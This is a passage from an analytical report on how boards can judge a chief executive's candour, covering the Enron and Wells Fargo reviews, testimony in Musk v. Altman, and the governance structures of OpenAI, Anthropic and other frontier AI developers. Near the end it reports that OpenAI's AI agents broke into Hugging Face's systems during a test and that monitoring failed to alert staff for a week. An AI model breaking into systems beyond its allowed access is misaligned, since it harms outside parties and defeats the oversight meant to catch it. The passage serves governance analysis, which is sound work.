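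Three more independent directors make it harder for Altman to dominate the board by winning over one or two people. They also make it harder, in one respect, to remove him. Four votes would still be enough, but four is the smallest possible majority of seven, and Mowshowitz points out that Altman can be counted on to vote for himself.

### Enron and Wells Fargo

Enron's board set up a special committee in October 2001, after questions about the company's dealings with partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. William Powers, the dean of the University of Texas law school, joined the board to chair it. Its lawyers came from Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, which became part of WilmerHale in 2004. The investigation took about three months, roughly as long as the OpenAI review, and produced a report of about 200 pages that became public in February 2002.

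The Powers committee examined only the partnerships, not the rest of Enron's accounts. It found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships and a colleague, Michael Kopper, at least $10 million, and that Enron had overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters. It blamed senior managers, the auditor Arthur Andersen and Enron's own board by name. The committee disclosed that Fastow and Kopper had refused to answer most or all of the investigators' questions, so readers could allow for this.

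Wells Fargo, a large US bank, faced a question closer to OpenAI's, because its directors thought that managers had withheld information from them. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. Four independent directors investigated with the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which conducted 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. In April 2017 they published a report of about 110 pages.

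Wells Fargo's independent directors concluded that Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank, had played down improper sales practices to the board, and that John Stumpf, the former chief executive, had been far too slow to act. Directors learned only from the bank's settlement with regulators in September 2016 that it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practices. The board took back a further $75 million in pay from the two executives. Tolstedt declined an interview on her lawyers' advice. The report's main weakness was that directors who had overseen the bank were examining their own oversight, and critics thought they had been easy on themselves.

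Neither case is a perfect comparison. Enron was bankrupt when its report came out, and Stumpf and Tolstedt had already left Wells Fargo, so those boards risked less by being candid than OpenAI's would have. Altman was still running OpenAI, and a published account of his failings, if the lawyers found any, would have hurt the company. But outsiders most need the findings when the executive under investigation still has the job.

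### A checklist for grading a review

The answers for OpenAI below rest on what it published and on The New Yorker's reporting.

| Question | Enron, 2002 | Wells Fargo, 2017 | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the committee members free of responsibility for the events? | Partly; one had long been a director | No | Yes |
| Could they report bad news without reopening a crisis? | Yes | Mostly | No |
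| Did the lawyers look at the conduct in dispute? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| Was the executive away from the job during the interviews? | Fastow was | Yes | No |
| Do readers know which important witnesses refused? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the investigators write a report? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can outsiders read it? | Yes | Yes | Summary only |
| Did the committee publish a finding on each main allegation? | Yes | Yes | No |
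| Did it name people and describe what each did? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did it publish evidence that outsiders can check? | Yes | Yes | No |

The questions differ in importance, so counting the answers would be a mistake. When the dispute is about candour, the most important question is whether the committee published a finding on each main allegation. A review that does this can still be useful despite several other weaknesses, as the Wells Fargo report was, because outsiders can compare its findings with later evidence.

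The rest of the list helps a reader judge how much a favourable result should count. The invented board from earlier puts the chance that its chief executive is misleading it at 31%. If a rigorous review would clear 90% of honest chief executives and 20% of misleading ones, being cleared by it would lower that chance to about 9%. If a lenient review would clear 95% of the honest ones and 80% of the misleading ones, being cleared by it would lower the chance only to about 27%. For anyone who has seen only the summary, OpenAI's review is probably closer to the lenient kind, because the one finding that people read as a clearance is consistent with a chief executive having misled his board.

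## Checking the judgement through courts, regulators and the press

Courts, regulators and reporters can obtain evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. OpenAI paid for its own review of Altman's dismissal and published only a summary. Two years later, Altman and the directors who had dismissed him testified under oath in a lawsuit that the company had tried to stop. But courts, regulators and reporters don't set out to decide whether a board judged its chief executive correctly, so outsiders have to pick out the evidence that bears on that question.

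### What a lawsuit can force into the open

In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial. Witnesses who lie risk prosecution for perjury, which people interviewed by a company's own lawyers normally don't. Outsiders see this material only if it reaches the public court file. In Elon Musk's case against Altman and OpenAI, thousands of pages became public before the trial, including excerpts from the depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, according to techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the case was partly about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify".

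Musk claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves and breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use his donations for their intended purpose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but let the trust claim go to trial. Musk wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit and the court to remove Altman and Brockman, so a judge might have removed Altman for good, which the directors had failed to do in 2023. But nobody had asked the court to decide whether the directors were right to dismiss him, and the dismissal came in only as evidence that he was dishonest and no longer served the mission.

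The format also limited what jurors heard. The judge gave Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft a fixed number of hours each, which court staff counted "like a chess clock", according to Local News Matters. Time spent on November 2023 therefore left less for the claims that could decide the case. Jurors saw Toner, McCauley and Murati only on video, and saw only segments of McCauley's. The full depositions, where public, are a better source for judging whether the directors were right.

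### Four witnesses on trust and oversight

Toner said she was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. She inferred that Altman was not motivated to help directors oversee him, but she would have been equally uninformed if he had simply given the board little thought. Her answer is stronger evidence that directors were used to knowing little a year before they acted than it is of Altman's motives.

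McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but that it worked only if the organisation's leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice. She described repeated crises she blamed on Altman's behaviour, and said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty. Her testimony is good evidence of what the directors believed, but weaker evidence about the culture, which she knew about mainly from others.

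Murati's complaint was more specific. According to Khaleej Times, she said that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", and that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others. She also criticised the directors, saying they had not followed a process that people could trust, which makes her testimony about Altman more believable.

Sutskever told jurors that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe creation of artificial general intelligence. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he also said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". That is hard to reconcile with Murati's statement that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive, though she may have discussed his removal without favouring it, or changed her mind when the company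 seemed about to collapse. Either way, Sutskever, who wrote the file, and Murati, who supplied most of it, had compared views before the directors read it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had never discussed the matter.

DW reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy. Some of the seven had also shared their concerns with others in the group.

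### The other side: Altman, Taylor and Nadella

Molo opened his cross-examination of Altman by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman replied, "I believe so," Bloomberg Government reported. Asked whether he had misled people in business, he said, "I do not think so." Altman also criticised how the old directors had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

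These exchanges made headlines but are almost useless as evidence, because an honest chief executive and a dishonest one would give the same answers. A more useful question would be who told him that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, because the lawyers could then question the person he named.

Bret Taylor chairs both OpenAI's board and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He testified that OpenAI had received a formal takeover offer from a consortium led by Musk's AI company, xAI. His testimony helps to show why Musk might want to damage OpenAI, but it has no bearing on Altman's candour. Taylor joined the board after Altman's dismissal, so he had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman had told the previous directors.

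Satya Nadella called Microsoft's investment in OpenAI a "calculated risk" and said the early spending was worthwhile for the marketing benefits, according to Reuters. He knew Altman as a business partner, and a chief executive may treat a large investor with more care than a part-time board. A remark he made in 2023 is better evidence about governability. Shivon Zilis, the former director, recalled Nadella saying of OpenAI that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She took this to mean complete control and found it terrifying. If she was right, OpenAI's directors could not have replaced their chief executive without Microsoft's cooperation, whatever their legal powers.

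Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, gave the warmest account of its leaders. He said that Altman and Brockman worked unbelievably hard and that the company was deeply committed to safety. He agreed that his shares had been worth more than $10 million. Achiam can stand up to powerful people. In 2018 he told Musk to his face that a race to build advanced AI would be unsafe, and by his account Musk called him a "jackass". But Achiam was not on the board, so he could not say whether Altman had kept the board informed.

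The table sets out what each main witness stood to gain or lose and which records from the time might support them.

| Witness | Interest in the outcome | Records from the time |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | Voted for the dismissal and lost her board seat | The directors' 2023 statement gives the same reason, lack of candour |
| McCauley | Voted for the dismissal and lost her board seat | The same statement |
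| Murati | Co-founded an AI start-up after leaving OpenAI | Her messages in Sutskever's memo |
| Sutskever | Founded a rival AI company, but his OpenAI stake had grown from about $5 billion to $7 billion in six months | The memo itself |
| Altman | His job and his reputation | General denials, which no document can easily confirm or refute |
| Taylor | Chairs the board that kept Altman | None on 2023, because he joined later |
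| Nadella | Microsoft had invested $13 billion and was a defendant | Contracts with OpenAI, which do not touch on candour |

A record made in 2023 shows that a witness did not invent a complaint for the trial, but not that the complaint was true.

Records can also correct a witness. Zilis testified that she now remembered messages she had not recalled in her deposition, because she had since reviewed the documents many times. Lawyers also read out a text she had sent Altman after his dismissal, in which she offered sympathy and said she had "no idea what's going on". The text does not contradict her testimony that she had raised concerns about him, since people can be kind to someone they have complained about. When she testified, she worked for one of Musk's companies and his lawyers represented her, so a written complaint from 2022 would be better evidence than her memory.

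### What the experts disagreed about

David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, assumed the facts that Molo expected to prove and said what they would mean for a nonprofit board. If Altman had failed to give directors complete and reliable information, Schizer said, that was unacceptable. He also thought that OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value in deals with Microsoft in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return.

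Schizer estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000, or 200 to 250 hours of work at his hourly rate. OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson pressed him on his ignorance of AI and asked whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not afford, given that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more money if its board had done its job.

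Local News Matters reported the testimony of three experts whom OpenAI called in reply. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, found that 92% of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. He said a subsidiary can be larger than its parent, as with the Hershey chocolate company, which is owned by a trust that runs a school for poor children. In most of the cases he examined, the nonprofit had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, said that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had offered some opinions on the Microsoft deals without any quantitative analysis. Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, traced Musk's donations and concluded that OpenAI had spent them on its mission.

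These are serious answers to Schizer on OpenAI's structure and the price of its deals. They don't address his view that a board should not accept unreliable information from its chief executive, which few governance experts would reject. No governance expert could settle the dispute that matters for the 2023 directors, which is whether Altman gave them unreliable information.

Hemel's comparison also concerns formal control. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal control than most, but it could not make its dismissal of the chief executive last five days. A useful comparison for governability would count how often the boards of those 100 charities had overruled or replaced the head of a large subsidiary, and record what happened next.

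### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a unanimous jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. On the verdict form, jurors first had to say whether the time limit barred each claim. They answered yes, so they did not decide whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had done anything wrong (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026).

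International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three counts as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. All three fall more than a year before the dismissal. The question that decided the case therefore concerned earlier harm, and jurors could answer it without deciding whether to believe Toner or Altman.

The jury was only advisory, as both sides had agreed in April, so Gonzalez Rogers had the final say (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). She dismissed the claims from the bench within minutes of the verdict and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Law360, 2026, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Two days later she adopted the verdict in a written order. A judge deciding the case alone would normally have written up the facts at length,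 and might have said which witnesses she believed about 2023. The quick verdict on time limits made that unnecessary.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk called the verdict a ruling on "a calendar technicality". He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but the verdict no more supports his claim that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" than it supports Savitt's account.

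Musk announced that he would appeal, and The Decoder's headline describes the appeal as already under way. By mid-August he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language account based on the court filings. A party must normally wait for a final judgment on every claim before appealing, and Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. On 19 May he had asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, but she had not yet ruled. Musk's company xAI has filed an appeal against OpenAI in a separate case about alleged theft of trade secrets.

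A successful appeal would not by itself show whether the 2023 board was right. The appeal court would review the ruling on time limits, and only a new trial could reopen the rest. The law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict has "no standing" with a higher court, so the ruling would have to rest on the judge's own reasoning. The case may also end privately, because in July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to lead confidential mediation.

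### Shareholders' demands for company records

Only a rich plaintiff can afford a lawsuit of this kind. Shareholders of a Delaware corporation have a cheaper option under section 220, which lets them, as well as directors, inspect company records for a proper purpose. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it, which is a low standard of proof. The Blue Bell shareholder used this right before suing and obtained the minutes, which did not mention listeria.

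Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally get the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, papers that directors received, annual accounts and a few other formal documents, with a three-year limit on some of them. They must describe what they want with reasonable precision. If a company kept no minutes, a court can order it to produce something equivalent. A shareholder who wants other records, such as emails, has to prove a compelling need by clear and convincing evidence. Before the change, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails if directors had conducted company business by email.

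This matters more for disputes about candour than for most others. To show that a chief executive misled directors, a shareholder needs evidence of both what the directors were told and what the chief executive knew. Board papers and minutes record the former, but evidence of the latter is usually in emails and chat messages, which are now much harder to get. Shareholders who make these demands are often preparing a lawsuit, so the extracts that reach the public tend to be the damaging ones. A charity normally has no shareholders to make a demand, so nobody could have used this route to get the records of OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023.

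### Attorneys general and federal regulators

State attorneys general can question a charity and demand its records without first suing. The California and Delaware attorneys general both investigated OpenAI around October 2025, when it was turning its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation. Neither objected to the change. California's attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's sent a letter of non-objection.

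This does not clear OpenAI's leaders. The officials had to decide whether the restructuring could go ahead, and they could accept it whether they privately thought the 2023 directors had been right or wrong. The memorandum itself provides that it has "no impact on any other case". U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records show that Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's witnesses tell jurors that they had negotiated with the two offices, but not the outcome, because nobody from either office was due to testify and Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined anyone about it.

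Federal regulators can also compel testimony, but the Securities and Exchange Commission pursues false statements to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues deception of consumers. A chief executive who misleads only the board may be outside the reach of both, unless directors pass on what they heard. These investigations are usually confidential, and many end in settlements that do not establish what happened.

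In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Musk over a tweet saying he had secured funding to take Tesla private, which it alleged was false. He settled within days without admitting or denying the allegation. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he gave up the chair for three years but remained chief executive. In 2023 a jury found him and Tesla not liable to shareholders over the same tweet. The settlement changed who led the board, which may have made Musk easier to govern, but it contained no finding about his honesty.

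### Reporters and leaked papers

Reporters can't force anyone to talk, but they can promise anonymity, publish within days and speak to people no lawyer would call as a witness. Nvidia's general counsel asked Jensen Huang about his relationships only after newspapers had reported on them. Before the depositions, most of what the public knew about OpenAI's dismissal of Altman came from reporters with inside sources.

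The sources decide what to leak, and readers often cannot tell whether two articles rely on the same person. Gonzalez Rogers excluded The Wall Street Journal's account of Altman's dismissal as hearsay, because nobody who wrote it would testify, and she barred the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted or responded to it. But she allowed questions about the article that Toner and McCauley had written for The Economist, because they could answer for their own words. Readers can apply the same rule by giving more weight to a named person's account of what he or she saw.

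Courtroom reports also need checking. Bloomberg Government wrote that Murati had described Musk as "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. Khaleej Times, which carried Reuters' report of the same testimony, wrote that she was describing Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony. Someone who read only the Bloomberg Government article would have thought that one of the main complaints about Altman was about Musk, his opponent.

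### Can later conduct test an earlier judgement?

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley have left OpenAI, and Altman has run it for three more years. Later evidence can help show whether the directors' suspicion was true, but whether they decided sensibly depends only on the information they had in November 2023.

OpenAI's success is the weakest evidence on either question. By the trial the company was worth around $852 billion, about ten times its value in November 2023. But a chief executive who misleads directors can still be brilliant at raising money, and companies with honest chief executives also grow quickly. Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were planning huge share offerings at the time, according to Ortutay and O'Brien, so part of OpenAI's growth probably came from growth across the industry. Nobody can know how OpenAI would have done under Murati or Emmett Shear. It might have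 collapsed, or grown almost as fast with a better-informed board.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying many companies at once, as Graham and colleagues did, but that method doesn't work for a single company.

Bad news about a company is also weak evidence about its chief executive. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that at the end of 2024 the company told her it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of advanced AI. She thought OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. Dissolving the team was a decision about priorities, which another chief executive under the same commercial pressure might also have made. It does not show that Altman misled anyone, though someone who sided with the old directors might see it as proof that they were right.

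Repeated conduct is better evidence. Murati testified that problems with Altman persisted after he returned. She said he was slow to make decisions, avoided controversial ones, and told people what they wanted to hear. Only the last bears directly on candour. She was also the main source for the original file, so her later testimony adds less than a new witness's would.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a new witness could add. The board described earlier puts the chance that its chief executive is misleading it at 31%. Someone with no link to the first complaints then reports being misled, which would happen under 50% of misleading chief executives and 20% of candid ones. The chance rises to 53%. If half of the misleading ones reform after surviving a dismissal, the same complaint raises the chance only to 44%.

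The absence of complaints is even weaker evidence. With the same figures, several years without a complaint would lower the chance from 31% to 22% if nobody reforms, and to 27% if half do. At OpenAI the drop would be smaller, because many of the people most likely to complain have left.

The most useful later evidence is a document that settles a question the directors were already asking, such as whether Altman had told them enough about his investments. Law360 reported that Musk's lawyers later valued Altman's stakes in companies that have made deals with OpenAI, including the energy company Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras, at more than $1.65 billion. That figure doesn't show that he hid anything, but comparing the dates he acquired each stake with what he had told the board by November 2023 would show whether the directors had been right to worry.

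## What boards of frontier AI developers can and cannot control

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but they had to take him back within five days. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, have changed their governance considerably since then. In 2026 two of them stopped or delayed training new models for safety reasons. Directors therefore need power over the models as well as over the chief executive, and the same people don't always hold both powers.

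### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for shareholders. These directors can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, as any Delaware board can. The Foundation's directors appoint the company's directors and can remove them, so if the company's board refused to act against Altman, the Foundation could replace it with one that would.

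The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on this before agreeing not to object to the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the Foundation's written consent before the company changes its mission, sells itself, or creates other shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation keeps these rights as long as it holds a special class of stock, which only its own board can decide to give up.

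The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company have nearly the same members. In mid-2026 OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors: Altman and seven whom OpenAI describes as independent, including Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo. All of them except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance", a fair concern, because two boards with different members could give a chief executive contradictory orders. But with this overlap, the Foundation's directors would mostly be judging their own decisions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that the Foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the company.

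The few directors who vote only on the Foundation's board could decide whether Altman stays. Suppose three of the company's six independent directors wanted him out and the other three sided with him. The company's board would vote four to three to keep him. The three who wanted him out could then turn to the Foundation's board, where Kolter might join them, but that vote would tie at four to four. On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, announced that he was joining the Foundation's board. He has no vote on the company's board. With his support, the group would win five to four and could replace the company's directors. These counts assume that Altman votes for himself and that nobody else has joined or left either board.

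Shareholders also have some power over the directors. Not For Private Gain found that two-thirds of the company's shareholders can remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the shares outside the Foundation to remove a director it wanted to keep, so they could not do it without Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the replacement, so the other shareholders could not install a director of their own.

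### What the attorneys general asked for

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI is "all of humanity". The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) are unusually detailed for a state with a reputation for hands-off charity regulation. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, such as lobbying or pricing, they may weigh both.

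California also requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, and to pay for experts to help the state review it. Senior managers must be available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board must be available to it twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain argues that some current directors have outside ties to OpenAI that could bias them.

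These duties give the state regular information, but that information comes from OpenAI. According to the memorandum, the attorney general relied solely on what the company told him. The mission and strategy committee must meet with his office, but the safety committee does not have to. A state lawyer would have to ask for the safety committee's minutes to find out whether directors had ever overruled Altman on a model.

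Donors probably can't help with enforcement. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* describes the conventional legal view that enforcement is up to state officials, although the verdict against Musk left open whether a donor could ever sue over a conversion like OpenAI's.

### The committee that can stop a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, holds the power over OpenAI's models. It can require safeguards and halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it.

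Managers make the ordinary decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards and Altman's leadership team approves or rejects them. The committee oversees the team's decisions and can overrule them. The attorneys general also required the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, but let him attend all board meetings and receive everything board members receive.

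The memorandum mentions halting a release, but much of the trouble in 2026 came from models that OpenAI was still training or testing. The committee can perhaps stop a training run too, because it oversees "model development" and the company must give it a right to approve safety decisions. According to Not For Private Gain, the September 2024 resolution that apparently sets out the committee's powers in full is not public. The Foundation must notify California if it wants to materially change the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require California's consent.

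It is also unclear what counts as a safety decision. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If moving such a team counts as ordinary staffing, the committee might have no say in it.

Kolter's right to receive whatever the company's directors receive would not have helped in 2022, when managers told the directors nothing about the launch of ChatGPT. A more useful clause lets the Foundation ask for the company's staff, research and models to support its mission. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this clause to have engineers run tests it chose and report the results directly to it.

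Christiano should help the committee know which tests to ask for. He led alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI until 2021, and later founded a research nonprofit and worked on testing models for the US government. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. A chief executive who wanted a docile committee would be unlikely to have chosen him. He has kept his government post, but according to the OpenAI Foundation he will take no part there in matters about OpenAI or in any evaluation of models, so the government can no longer use his expertise for that work.

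Christiano's appointment seems to satisfy one of Delaware's conditions, which gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who don't serve on the company's board. California's wording is narrower. It requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025, so on a strict reading one of the directors serving then must still give up a seat on the company's board.

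### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets five outside trustees elect and remove some of its directors. They do this through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) set out the original plan, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangement insulates the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, recently became a trustee.

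Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no published power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or to stop a model. Anthropic describes the Trust's job as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. Trustees who lost confidence in Amodei would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. Dismissing him would take three votes on a five-member board, so if the other two directors backed him, all three of the Trust's directors would have to vote against him. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 also had no votes to spare.

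*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that a large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the plan in 2023 called this a "failsafe". It protects the company against reckless trustees, but it also means that investors could remove the check just when it started to cost them money. How likely that is depends on the majority required and on who holds the stock. If the required majority were 85%, one holder with a sixth of the votes could block a change, while at 67% a few large investors might be able to force one through together.

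Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026 probably changed the balance of control very little. The company sold 980 million shares, roughly one in twenty, so most of the stock stayed with earlier investors, founders and staff. According to the Associated Press, the first day's trading valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. The bigger change may be the pressure on directors, who can now see within minutes how the share price responds to a delayed model.

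### Companies whose founders hold the votes

One or two people can remove the directors at Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, and SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and has a majority of its votes. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, and holds most of its votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each, but neither is its chief executive.

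Alphabet is therefore the exception. Page and Brin can replace the chief executive within days if they agree to, so the chief executive is very governable, though more by these two shareholders than by the board. Nobody can do the same to Zuckerberg or Musk, who could replace any directors who tried.

Such directors can still be useful. A listed company must have an independent audit committee even if one person controls the votes, and a founder may value the directors' advice or fear the publicity if several resign at once. But a director who wanted to stop a dangerous model would need the founder to agree.

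The developers' own safety policies don't change this. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists what the published policies share, including promises to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready, and some form of internal and external oversight. The company writes its policy and can revise it. A board could hold a chief executive to such a promise, but only if the board could survive the resulting dispute.

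The table compares the five structures on the four questions that define governability. Outsiders can't see how a chief executive behaves in a board meeting, so the cells show what each structure gives directors to work with.

| Developer | Will directors hear what they need to know? | Who can make a decision to stop a model stick? | Who controls the directors' seats? | Could the board replace the chief executive? |
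|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From managers; the Foundation can also demand staff and resources | The Foundation's safety committee, for releases | The Foundation; two-thirds of shareholders can remove a few | Yes on paper, but staff and Microsoft could resist |
| Anthropic | From managers; the trustees also advise | The board | The Trust for a growing share, other stockholders for the rest | Yes on paper; nobody has tried |
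| Alphabet (Google) | From managers | The board, if Page and Brin allow it | Page and Brin | Yes, if Page and Brin agree |
| Meta | From Zuckerberg and the managers he appoints | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Only until he replaced the directors |
| SpaceX (xAI) | From Musk and the managers he appoints | Musk | Musk | Only until he replaced the directors |

OpenAI has the strongest written controls of the five, but it is also the only one where a board has tried and failed to use its main power, dismissal, against the chief executive. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, and its failure supports Weissman's point more strongly than if it had never tried.

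### Why directors find this harder than selling groceries

A supermarket's directors can usually reverse a bad decision even if they learn of it a month late, but directors of an AI developer often have less time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. OpenAI responded with new monitoring tools. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No board can meet that fast, but directors can approve the rule beforehand, and afterwards they can read the list of alarms and ask why staff dismissed any of them.

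Candour also has limits, because the chief executive may not know what has happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to find out about the breach because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. During that week, Altman could have answered every question from the board honestly and still have misled it. A board that checks only whether the chief executive passes on bad news would have found nothing wrong. It also needs to ask how the company would find out about a problem, and to have someone test the monitoring by triggering its alerts on purpose.

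Even complete information is hard for directors to judge. Christiano puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and describes these numbers as subjective beliefs. Suppose a committee thinks a necessary delay to a model prevents 49 times as much harm as a needless one causes. By the same rule that boards can use for a warning, it should delay once the chance that the delay is necessary reaches 2%. To apply that rule, directors have to tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk, and no test of a new model is that precise. The person who summarizes the evidence will have a large influence on the answer, and usually works for the chief executive.

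Helen Toner said in a radio interview, WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latest models, citing safety concerns*, that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely and that companies are "improvising as they go". A food company's directors can compare its listeria tests with an outside standard. Most risks from advanced AI have no such standard yet, so directors can only compare a company's results with limits the company chose.

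Financial commitments make it harder for a board to halt development. A frontier developer needs enormous amounts of computing power, and a few companies supply most of it. Some of them also invest in the developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. If a developer had promised to pay $30 billion a year for computing power, a six-week halt would leave about $3.5 billion of it without its intended use, although the company could use some of the machines for safety research or serving customers. Its directors would also have to explain the halt to a supplier who could later offer better terms to a competitor. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI had so little spare capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month plan.

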